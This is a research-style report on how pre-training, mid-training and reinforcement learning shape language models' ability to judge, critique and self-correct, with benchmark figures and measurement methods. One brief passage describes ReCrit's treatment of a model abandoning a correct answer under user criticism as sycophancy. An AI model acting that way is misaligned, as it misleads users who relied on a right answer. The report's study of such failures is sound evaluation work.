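# How Training Data Gives Language Models the Ability to Judge and Critique

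## What judging and critiquing mean, and how training data could cause them

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). It writes answers, essays and computer code by picking one token at a time. Developers also use language models on existing text, to mark answers, find bugs, choose the better of two replies or rewrite a weak draft. These uses matter because one model's judgments can determine which examples another model trains on and which of its outputs earn a reward. It is far from obvious which part of a model's training gives it the ability to judge and critique.

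Judging, critiquing, refining and self-correction are different things, and an arithmetic problem from *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) can illustrate each. Heather buys two four-razor packs priced at $4 each. The second pack is free and she has a $2 coupon. The task is to find the price per razor. PaLM-2-L, a large Google model of the time, answered 75 cents. It counted $8 for both packs, subtracted the coupon and divided $6 by eight. Judging means giving a verdict on that answer, in this case "incorrect". A score, or a choice between two answers, is also a judgement. Critiquing means saying what is wrong, where and why, in this case that the solution includes the price of a pack that was free. Refining means producing a better answer after the critique. Here, $4 less $2 leaves $2, or 25 cents a razor. Self-correction would have meant the model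 noticing the free pack halfway through its own solution and fixing the calculation.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the same distinctions as mappings between texts. If Q is a question, A an answer and C a critique, then judging maps (Q, A) to yes or no, critiquing maps (Q, A) to C, and refining maps (Q, A, C) to a new A. The paper adds a fourth task, judging the critique itself, which maps (Q, A, C) to yes or no.

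A model's skill at judging does not always match its skill at critiquing. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers and chose between them, once by the model's own verdicts and once by how severe a flaw its critiques had exposed. The verdicts picked better answers on summaries and logic puzzles, while the critiques picked better answers on addition and reading comprehension. A model can therefore mark a summary as flawed and still fail to write down the flaw. The loose use of "critique" in the literature hides this difference. Luo and colleagues define critique ability as identifying flaws in responses, but they score only the final verdict, so by the definitions above they measured judging. Their reason is that sound reasoning and right answers usually go together.

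### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and the kind of text changes from one stage to the next. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because all of its training data is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the following sequence for the version that reasons in writing before it answers.

| Stage | Amount | What the model trains on |
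|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Web pages (about three quarters), academic PDFs, code, mathematics pages, encyclopedias |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | Selected web text, mathematics, code, question-answer pairs, instructions, reasoning traces |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens | Long documents, such as academic papers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.3 million examples | Prompts with model-written reasoning and answers |
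| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | A better and a worse response to the same prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | The model's own outputs, with a reward for each |

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pre-training and the rest of base-model training together use over 90% of the compute. The Olmo team deliberately kept exercise-like material, such as question-answer pairs and chats, out of the pre-training mix. Anything the model learns about checking at this stage comes from ordinary writing, such as a forum reply that corrects an earlier one.

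Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, selected collection, and adds explicit examples of checking. Ettinger and colleagues built about 2.3 billion tokens of "meta-reasoning" data, with tasks such as debugging a program, and included about 840 million of them in the mix, less than 1% of the total. They designed this data to teach seven skills, including evaluation and backtracking. The mix also contains other reasoning traces, which are the step-by-step thinking that reasoning models write out. A model that has finished these stages but has not yet learned to follow instructions is called a base model, and all later training is called post-training.

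Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example responses. Olmo 3's examples came mostly from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. When an example contains a wrong step that is later retracted, the model also learns to imitate the retraction.

Preference tuning uses preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Some developers train a separate reward model on such pairs to give any response a numerical score. The Olmo team instead adjusted the language model directly towards the preferred responses. The team took the preferred response in each pair from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model. They relied on the difference in strength between the models instead of having a person or model compare the two responses.

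In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn reward. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference, and for code, it runs tests. For open-ended chat, another language model gives a score between 0 and 1, so its judging ability, including any faults, affects what the new model learns. The team also ran RL directly on the base model, with no fine-tuning in between. This method, called zero-RL, is useful to researchers because it removes the stage in which the model imitates example responses.

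### Three possible sources

The ability to judge and critique might come from ordinary text, from explicit examples of checking, or from reward. If ordinary text is enough, a base model that has never seen corrections written for training should judge better than chance. If explicit examples are necessary, a model trained without them should fail. If reward creates the ability, it should appear only after reinforcement learning. A mixture is probably more likely. For example, earlier text might make the habit possible, and reward might only make it more frequent.

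*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted mistakes in the written reasoning of several models. The models sometimes recovered and gave the right final answer without mentioning the error. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this recovery, and they could control error detection by strengthening or weakening it. Examining the finished models left open whether pre-training or post-training had produced the pattern.

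This report follows *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) in saying that a property of the data causes a behaviour if a controlled change to that property measurably changes the behaviour. The property need not be the only cause, and removing it may not eliminate the behaviour. Under this definition, web text, correction examples and reward could all be causes of the same ability, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

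### Four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The easiest evidence to get comes from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Testing each copy shows when an ability appears. Olmo 3 has public checkpoints that allow this, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent open model with checkpoints released from every major stage. An ability that is present before RL did not originate in RL, so checkpoints can rule out some explanations, but they are poor evidence of what did produce the ability because so much changes at once. During mid-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on a group of mathematics benchmarks and from 19.8 to 31.9 on coding. If its judging had improved over the same period, the cause could have been the debugging exercises, the mathematics text, or simply the model's improvement at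 the problems whose answers it was judging. Scores partway through a run also depend on the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment at each training step and is unrelated to the content of the data.

Researchers can study a wider range of data by comparing finished models with different training histories, as the early work on critique did. At OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues collected critiques from human labellers, mainly of short summaries, and fine-tuned five pre-trained models on them. Labellers who saw the best model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw on purpose, labellers caught it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to find flaws in, and only the larger models could use critiques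 to improve their summaries.

But the five models had different pre-training datasets, as Saunders and colleagues point out, so the larger models differed from the smaller ones in training text as well as size. The comparison models had learned to follow instructions but had never trained on the critique task, and they still wrote surprisingly helpful critiques, though less helpful than those of the fine-tuned model. Some of the ability evidently came from something other than the human critiques.

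A year later, Luo and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested models that had only been through pre-training. They assembled 3,000 question-and-answer items from mathematics, coding and question-answering benchmarks, showed each model a few worked examples in the prompt, and asked whether each answer was right. Models of medium size or smaller did about as well as random guessing. Only PaLM-2-L was clearly better on mathematics and question answering, and even it scored just 54.14% on code, barely above chance. This suggests that the ability appears with scale. The study compared model sizes and families without deliberately varying the training data, so it does not show which text was responsible. The earlier study did not isolate that text either.

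Comparisons of newer models have the same problem, because outsiders seldom know what data the models were trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. None of the 27 open-weight releases, which provide the finished model without its training materials, met the criterion for disclosing how much of the pre-training text came from each domain. Only three of the 14 more open releases did.

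Even if every developer published everything, a deeper confound would remain, since a model may judge better only because it solves problems better. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) describes a judge with no reference answer that works out its own solution, which is right with some probability *c*, and checks whether the candidate answer matches. Its verdicts can then be no more informative than its own problem-solving. This account is meant for questions with a single answer, and it fails when a simple local check is enough, such as spotting a wrong unit or one bad step in a proof. Models tend to check solution steps more reliably than they write them, and *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports this generation-verification gap for difficult mathematics.

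The measurements mostly support this worry. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) studied 37 models and found that, among the 21 post-trained ones, those that solved more problems also verified answers more accurately. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found the same relation when they asked models to pick the better of two responses. When they put the correct answer in the prompt, the models' judging accuracy converged near 95%, which suggests that not knowing the answer had been the main obstacle. But without the answer in the prompt, the models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve. Judging therefore requires some ability beyond solving, and training data might affect either one.

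Influence functions estimate which training documents affected a particular output by approximating how the output would change if a training example were removed or given more weight. They identify specific documents without retraining the model. However, the estimate may be wrong, and even a correct one may identify text that taught the model to solve the problem rather than check it. Results from a simpler method, searching the training data for documents relevant to a question, also suggest caution. Nadkarni and colleagues took exam questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had just learned to answer, replaced the documents that a keyword search ranked highest, and repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 46.8%, still well above the 26.9% that a fixed guess would earn, so the search had found only some of the text that mattered. Judging should be harder to trace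 this way, since a model may learn to check from a program and apply that skill to an arithmetic problem about razors that shares no keywords with the program.

The strongest evidence comes from a data intervention, which means training otherwise identical models on data that differ in one chosen respect. Nadkarni and colleagues describe a way to do this without a full training run. They return to a saved checkpoint, edit the next batch of documents, and resume training with the same settings and the same order of text. In one experiment, they tested whether a model learns a fact such as Paris being the capital of France from documents that mention both names. Replacing documents that mentioned both names lowered accuracy on those facts, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a simple guessing baseline. Replacing every document that mentioned either name eliminated the learning,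 but required changing 17.3% to 43.7% of the batch.

Two precautions in that experiment apply equally to studies of judging. The researchers tested facts they had not targeted, and the model's knowledge of these hardly changed, so the edits had not merely made the model worse overall. They also ran each condition five times because even exact repeats of the training gave different results. Interventions can still be confounded, since removing many documents also changes word frequencies and the balance of subjects. A very small edit may be too weak to have a measurable effect, and an edit to one short stretch of training could easily miss an ability that builds up over trillions of tokens.

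In studies of judging, choosing what to measure matters as much as controlling the data. Ettinger and colleagues trained one of their intermediate mid-training mixes with and without instruction data and reasoning traces, holding the total number of tokens constant. The average benchmark score was 50.7 with them and 48.8 without, and mathematics rose from 43.1 to 48.7. This was a controlled experiment, but it changed two kinds of data together, and the benchmarks tested knowledge and problem-solving, not judging. The effect of teaching a model to check is even harder to isolate in a smaller test from the same project, which added the meta-reasoning exercises, along with puzzles whose answers a program can verify, to a short training run on web text. The score on grade-school mathematics went from 18.4 to 26.8, and on a standard coding test from 7.9 to 19.5. The new data, written partly to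 teach evaluation and backtracking, had made the model better at solving problems. If its judging also improved, crediting the lessons in checking would require comparing its verdicts on problems that it could solve equally well with and without the new data.

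## Measuring judging and critiquing separately from problem-solving

The simplest way to measure judging is to show a model a set of answers, ask whether each is right, and count its correct verdicts. This count depends heavily on how many of the answers are right. If 80 out of 100 solutions are wrong, a model that answers "wrong" every time without checking anything gets 80 verdicts right, and can outscore a model that checks each solution but makes some mistakes.

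| | Wrong solutions caught | Right solutions passed | Verdict accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80% | 0% |
| Model B | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 72% | 75% |

Model A ranks higher on verdict accuracy. The harmonic mean of the two percentages is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low whenever either percentage is low.

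This imbalance occurs in real tests. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 step-by-step mathematics solutions written by models, chosen so that half had right final answers. But in the hardest of its four sets, experts found a wrong step in 51.8% of the solutions whose final answer was right. That set had 759 flawed solutions and 241 sound ones, so a model that called everything flawed would be right 75.9% of the time. ProcessBench therefore reports the harmonic mean, or F1 score. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses the same score because many critique tests have the opposite imbalance, with mostly correct answers. Luo and colleagues instead sampled one right and one wrong response for each question and model. Where they could, they used the model's most frequent wrong answer, because obvious errors are a poor test of a judge.

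### Finding the error, explaining it and fixing it

A model may judge a solution correctly by luck, so ProcessBench requires it to give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Later errors do not count because it is unclear whether a step that builds on a mistake is itself wrong. If a solution miscalculates x as 2 instead of 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still give wrong numbers. *MPBench* (2025) has a separate task of finding every error. Even experts find it difficult to locate errors. On the flawed solutions in ProcessBench's hardest set, the first three annotators all agreed only 47.8% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions for lack of agreement.

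Scoring by step number can also penalise a good critique. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-4 checked a solution with the signs of sine and cosine reversed. GPT-4 explained the mistake correctly but placed it in step 3, while the label was step 2. ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, so GPT-4 may have counted from 1. In the study, GPT-4 and GPT-5 located only 5% to 10% of first errors but correctly passed 73% to 97% of sound solutions. A counting mismatch would produce this pattern, since the label for "no error" is −1 under either numbering. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models could not find the errors.

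A model can also get the verdict right without examining the solution. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a step wrongly asserts that two numbers must both be divisible by 4. A small Qwen model repeated the assertion and called the step correct. If the step had been sound, the same repetition would have received full credit.

Researchers score the explanation itself by comparing it with a human one. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to turn human feedback into a checklist and to match the claims in a model's critique to the items on it. If the critique makes *a* claims, the checklist has *h* items, and the matches add up to *M*, the score is 2*M*/(*a* + *h*). A critique with five claims, three of which fully match a four-item checklist, scores 6/9, or 0.67. Adding five irrelevant claims would lower this to 6/14, or 0.43, but so would adding five true criticisms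 that the human had not made. Any matching errors by GPT-5.5 also affect the score. Scores also depend on which answers are critiqued. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), which has a model grade critiques against a reference critique, found that answers of medium quality were the hardest to critique.

*RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by the accuracy of the solution that a model writes after it, rather than by grading the critique's text. This is closer to what developers want from a critic, but it mixes the critic's skill with the reviser's, since the reviser might ignore the critique and solve the problem afresh. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), good critiques improved results without necessarily addressing the answer under revision. The paper attributes this to general guidance in the critiques, such as a reminder of a missing constraint. Improvement after revision is therefore poor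 evidence that the critic found the specific error.

The gain from revision also depends on how many answers need fixing. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports verdict accuracy and refinement gain separately for a critic working with a small reasoning model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the critic's verdicts were 93% accurate, but revision added 2 points to an already high score. On the harder TheoremQA, the verdicts were 51% accurate and revision added 8.75 points. Judged by the gain alone, the critic would seem better on TheoremQA, where its verdicts were much less accurate.

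An average gain can also hide damage. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, revision corrects 15 wrong ones and spoils 10 right ones. Accuracy rises by 5 points, but a user whose answer was right has reason to avoid this critic. For this reason, *ReCrit* (2026) treats corrections and spoiled answers separately, and classifies abandoning a right answer under a user's criticism as sycophancy.

### Testing checking and solving on the same problems

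None of these measures separates skill at checking from skill at solving, so several recent benchmarks test both. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) introduces 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a copy in which one changed value or assumption makes the situation impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. The prompt gives no warning, and the model must end its reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". This tests whether the model checks the question, which is similar but not identical to judging an answer.

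Across 14 models, those that solved more problems generally rejected more impossible ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but there were large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 of the 30 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand, not because it had found a flaw.

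Yang and Wang then compared the models only on pairs whose valid version both had solved. Opus 5 rejected 13 impossible problems that Opus 4.8 accepted, and Opus 4.8 rejected one that Opus 5 accepted. This looks like a difference in checking between models of equal solving ability, but it may not be stable. When the researchers repeated the test about a day later, Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30 impossible problems, down from 23, and Opus 4.8 rejected 9. Both models' solving scores had hardly changed. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed Opus 5 or its answers varied that much between runs.

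The form of the question had an even larger effect. Opus 4.8 went from 9 rejections to 30 when the prompt allowed the answers "solved" and "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. It also solved 19 of the valid problems instead of 24. No training took place between the two conditions, but a researcher who saw the same jump between two checkpoints could easily attribute it to the training data. Studies of training therefore need identical prompts and repeated runs.

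The benchmark also separates verdicts from critiques. Three of the newer models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject a total of 12 impossible problems in the first round. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model described the flaw and solved a corrected version, but still reported "solved". Grading only the verdict would count these 11 replies as failures to notice the flaw. *RPCBench* (2026) found a related gap in responses to requests for recommendations. Of the responses whose written reasoning identified a faulty premise, 26.9% did not mention it in the final answer.

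Models often fail to object to flawed inputs when nobody asks them to check. In *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, models detected an average of 33.2% of flawed inputs. Scores differed more between model families than between sizes within a family, and the paper attributes this to the training that members of a family share. That explanation is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot confirm it.

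### The injected-error test

Self-correction needs a different test, because a model in the middle of a solution gives no verdict. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, looked for revision markers, words such as "wait" with which a model announces that it is reconsidering. Applied to the razor problem from the previous section, their test would work like this:

1. Take a correct partial solution: "The second pack is free, so Heather pays $4. With the coupon she pays 4 − 2 = $2."
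2. Make a copy with one arithmetic error: "With the coupon she pays 4 − 2 = $3."
3. Have the model continue both texts.
4. Record whether a revision marker appears within the next two sentences.
5. Repeat this for many problems. The hit rate is the share of flawed texts followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct texts followed by one.

Both texts concern the same problem, so the problem's difficulty cannot explain a difference between the two rates, but the model still has to be able to do the arithmetic.

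Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of human perception, converts the two rates into two more useful numbers. It assumes that each step gives the model some amount of evidence of an error, and that the model writes "wait" when the evidence passes a threshold. Flawed steps give more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

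d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that markers are equally common after right and wrong steps. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls a positive c conservative, and a lower c means that the model needs less evidence before it writes "wait". Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers adjust the counts slightly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual correction, (hits + 0.5)/(number of errors + 1), which turns 20 hits out of 20 into 97.6%. With enough examples, Model A from the start of this section would have a d′ near 0 and a very low c.

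Kou and colleagues applied the test to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 before and after zero-RL on mathematics. The base model already used "wait", which it had picked up during mid-training.

| "Wait" in Olmo 3 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 47.1% | 19.9% | −0.07 | −0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 0.63 | −0.66 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

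After RL, the model wrote "wait" more often after both wrong and right steps, but the increase was much larger after wrong ones. A lower threshold (c) alone cannot explain this, because if sensitivity (d′) had stayed at 0.77 while false alarms rose to 25.4%, the hit rate would have reached only about 54%. Better sensitivity alone cannot explain it either. With d′ at 1.29 and c still at 0.46, hits would have risen to about 57%, but false alarms would have fallen to about 13%. So the model became better at distinguishing wrong steps from right ones, and also readier to write "wait" after either. Kou and colleagues predicted before the experiment that RL would loosen the connection between markers and errors, and the result contradicted that prediction.

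Even the improved signal is weak evidence about any single step when errors are rare. If one step in 20 were wrong and these rates held, then before RL about 11% of the "waits" would follow an error, and after RL about 13% would.

The same analysis works for a judge's verdicts, with "reject" in place of "wait". In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The reviewers also saw an account of how the recommending model had supposedly checked its work. They caught over 99% of the bad recommendations and correctly named the broken requirement in 98% of those cases. But as the account became more detailed, the share of good recommendations that one reviewer rejected rose from 58% to 96%. This reviewer would have scored almost perfectly on a test containing only bad recommendations.

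The injected-error test also has limits. Its formulas assume that evidence varies equally for right and wrong steps. When it doesn't, d′ can shift even if only the threshold has moved, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative measure for such cases. Kou and colleagues also planted only arithmetic errors. In addition, a model may recover from a planted error without writing a marker. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, three DeepSeek-R1 models recovered silently in 55% to 78% of grade-school problems with a planted error, and corrected the error in writing in fewer than 6%. A test based on markers would miss nearly all of these recoveries.

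Models may also recover more easily from planted errors than from their own. When the smallest of those models reached a wrong conclusion on its own, its final answer was right only about one time in nine. Those problems were probably harder, so this figure is not directly comparable with the one for planted errors. Still, a model that recovers from planted errors will not necessarily correct its own mistakes in normal use.

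### When another model labels the behaviour

Counting markers misses corrections that use other words. Many researchers therefore have a language model read each sentence and decide whether it revises an earlier one. Kou and colleagues checked this method against human labels on 60 sentences written by Olmo 3, some from before RL and some from a late checkpoint. Ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled the sentences without seeing suggested answers, and agreed on one label for each through discussion. Two models labelled the same sentences. The percentages below are weighted to represent Olmo 3's writing as a whole.

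| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions before RL | Revisions late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The audit shows how a judge can reverse a trend. Qwen2.5-7B's labels showed that RL had halved the rate of revision, but the human labels showed that revision had become about twelve times as common, and gpt-oss-20b's labels showed nearly the same rise. The size of the increase is uncertain because the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the human-labeled rate after RL runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. Both judges are also small models by current standards, and a stronger one might have made fewer mistakes.

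This was hard to predict from Qwen2.5-7B's overall agreement with the human labels. Its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.64, not far below the 0.71 of gpt-oss-20b. But its errors were concentrated in text from the earlier checkpoint, where revisions were so rare that false alarms far outnumbered them. On the later text, its estimate was close to the human figure. If the errors had been spread evenly over both checkpoints, they would have made the trend less clear without reversing it.

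This matters for any study of whether a stage of training created self-correction, because the evidence is usually a change in a labelled behaviour between checkpoints. Training also changes a model's style, which may affect a judge's labels. Researchers who use a model to label behaviour should therefore check a blind sample against human labels at every checkpoint they compare, and report missed cases and false alarms separately for each. In another of Kou and colleagues' audits, of 40 passages following an inserted word, Qwen2.5-7B detected only 26.8% of the revisions that people had identified. Kou and colleagues based their main conclusions on direct word counts rather than the model's labels.

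## What ordinary pre-training already supplies

DeepSeek, which made the reasoning model R1, described reflection as emerging during reinforcement learning. If so, a model still in pre-training should rarely recover from a mistake. Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), using OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They gave partly trained models a question followed by a wrong solution and checked whether the models still reached the right answer.

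In one problem, Mark buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic for three hours at $50 an hour. The prompt includes a wrong solution that correctly works out $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic, but concludes that Mark paid $80 in total. The prompt then ends with the word "Wait," and the model continues. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, less than a tenth of the way through pre-training and never trained on instructions or rewards, correctly critiqued the solution, writing "I forgot to include the cost of the mechanic", and corrected the answer to $230.

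### Wrong solutions for 40 checkpoints

The researchers built six datasets of misleading solutions from existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Source of the misleading text | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | A correct solution with one change | 9,070 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | The same, with cleaner labels | A correct solution with one change | 8,223 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 27 kinds of reasoning task | Mistakes by DeepSeek-V3, or its arguments for a wrong answer | 6,511 |
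| CRUXEval, input version | Finding an input that gives a Python function's output | GPT-4o's reasoning towards an answer that fails when the code runs | 605 |
| CRUXEval, output version | Predicting a function's output | The same | 704 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | A similar passage that lacks the answer, with a wrong answer | 2,961 |

For the word problems, DeepSeek-V3 turned each correct solution into a short program, changed the program and translated it back into English. Of the seven kinds of change, some altered a starting quantity or an arithmetic operation, some added a needless step, and some left a step out. The researchers discarded any version that still gave the right answer.

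The researchers also tested the models on their own errors. Each checkpoint answered the original questions, and the researchers added "Wait," to its wrong solutions. To compare checkpoints on the same questions, they kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had failed. This left 113 GSM8K-Platinum questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Recoveries should be rare because these are the questions the models found hardest.

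The 40 checkpoints came from OLMo 2 models of three sizes and had trained on between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens. Pairing each checkpoint with each of six datasets gave 240 combinations. The researchers estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| | Errors from another source | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with at least one recovery | 231 of 240 | 154 of 240 |
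| Correlation of accuracy with log compute, average of six datasets | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Correlation of stated objections with log compute, average of six datasets | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The first row is weak evidence, because a combination counted if the model gave one right answer in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Seven of the 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard offer only two choices, so a model guessing at random would easily pass those. The correlations are more informative. With more training, models recovered more often from other sources' errors. They also objected to their own errors more often, but the rise in repairs was much less consistent. On TriviaQA, the correlation between compute and repairing their own errors was only 0.09.

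### Recovery without noticing

Shah and colleagues call reflection explicit when the model's text acknowledges and addresses a mistake, and implicit when the model reaches the right answer without doing so. Under these definitions, every right answer after a misleading start counts as reflection.

That is too generous, because a model could ignore the wrong solution and solve the problem from scratch, or guess in multiple-choice tasks. One of the seven kinds of change removed the last step of a correct solution, and a model that carried on calculating would supply the missing step without noticing the error. Another added a needless step at the end, so the right answer appeared just before it. Implicit reflection therefore mixes error detection with ordinary problem-solving, which also improves with compute. The researchers did not adjust for how many of the original questions each checkpoint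 could solve.

Explicit reflection is better evidence. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the models' replies, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones on 120 questions from each of three benchmarks. When it labelled a reply as explicit reflection, people agreed at least 95% of the time, although it missed between 24% and 39% of the cases that people found. On GSM8K, the share of problems where the reply contained an objection and the right answer had a correlation of 0.86 with log compute, compared with 0.01 for right answers without an objection. Almost all of the consistent improvement on these problems therefore came with a stated objection, which is hard to explain if the models were merely ignoring the text they were given.

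But an objection is not always a good critique. In one of the paper's examples of explicit reflection, the misleading solution falsely claims that a Python function deletes the last character of its result. A 32-billion-parameter checkpoint objected that the function was incorrect because it *should* delete the last character. It had accepted the planted error and criticized the code instead.

A more serious gap is that all the solutions were wrong, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. This may be why its results look so much better than those of Luo and colleagues, who tested models on right answers as well as wrong ones. OLMo 2 could often recover from an error when prompted to reconsider, but nobody tested whether it would leave a correct solution alone.

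The prompt mattered a great deal. On GSM8K-Platinum, the researchers also tried ending the wrong solution with no cue at all, and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Later checkpoints recovered more often even without a cue, and telling the models about the mistake raised accuracy substantially. Accuracy with "Wait," fell in between, and closely followed this formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × *B* + (1 − *e*) × *A*

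Here *e* is the share of replies that object explicitly, *B* is accuracy when the prompt admits a mistake, and *A* is the accuracy of replies that do not object when there is no cue. If a checkpoint objected 40% of the time, with *B* at 50% and *A* at 10%, the formula would give 26%. If the formula is right, a model that objects after "Wait," does about as well as one told about the mistake. The researchers controlled the cue, so its effect on accuracy is causal. The effect of the objection is less certain, since they did not control which solutions each model objected to.

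In another test, which used no cue or written reply, the researchers put either the right or the wrong final answer after the flawed reasoning and measured the probability the model assigned to each text. On average, the models assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer, because it followed from the reasoning. The difference shrank during training and nearly vanished at some 32-billion-parameter checkpoints, but it never reversed.

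### What OLMo 2 had read

OLMo 2's training data is public, so some explanations can be ruled out. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two training stages. The second includes 17 billion tokens of instruction data and almost 11 billion of mostly synthetic mathematics, along with GSM8K's training problems. All 40 checkpoints came from the first stage, so this material cannot explain their recoveries.

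The first stage used about 3.9 trillion tokens, of which 3.71 trillion came from web pages. The rest came from code, academic papers, mathematics pages, proofs and encyclopedias. The web pages were from a collection described in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which was built from crawls made before 2023. Reasoning models such as R1 did not exist then, so the pages cannot contain their traces.

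Li and colleagues filtered this web text by training a simple classifier to recognise good text and keeping the 10% of documents that it scored highest. Their examples of good text were synthetic instructions and responses from a dataset called OpenHermes 2.5, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The filter therefore favoured pages that answer questions and explain things. Such pages seem more likely than product listings to contain someone pointing out a mistake, but the researchers did not measure this.

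The choice of filter affected general ability. In a comparison of 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained on data from this filter scored 41.0 on a group of 22 tasks, while one whose filter used Wikipedia as its example of good text scored 35.7. No equivalent comparison exists for checking, so it is unclear whether Essential AI's results depend on the filter.

OLMo 2 had also learned little of the language people use when they reconsider. Kou and colleagues found that its finished 7-billion-parameter base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, less often than Olmo 3's. When Essential AI added "Wait," to the prompt, it gave the models a cue they would seldom have produced themselves.

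### Rare second thoughts and hidden states

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how often a base model reconsiders without a cue. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, solve 500 competition problems, then searched its solutions for 17 words and phrases such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". About 0.6% of the solutions, or roughly three, contained at least one.

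Even that figure may be too high as a measure of self-correction. In the paper's example, step 8 of a numbered solution begins by telling the reader to reconsider the relationship between two kinds of sequence. The keyword search found this sentence, but the model did not repair its solution and gave 2 as its final answer, when the correct answer is 504.

To get more cases to study, Zhu and colleagues took solutions from a version of the base model fine-tuned on reasoning traces. They cut each solution off just before the fine-tuned model wrote a marker such as "wait", and had the base model continue. The base model wrote a marker in 18.6% of cases, while the fine-tuned model did so in almost all of them. So the base model was far more likely to reconsider when continuing text in the style of a reasoning model. This does not show that it was responding to errors, since fine-tuned models often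 write "wait" before double-checking a correct step. The researchers also did not report how often the base model wrote a marker at points where the fine-tuned model had carried on without one.

The study's main contribution is evidence from inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers compared hidden states just before a marker with hidden states at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, with no marker in the next 100 tokens. On a two-dimensional map, the two groups formed separate clusters in the base model as well as the fine-tuned one.

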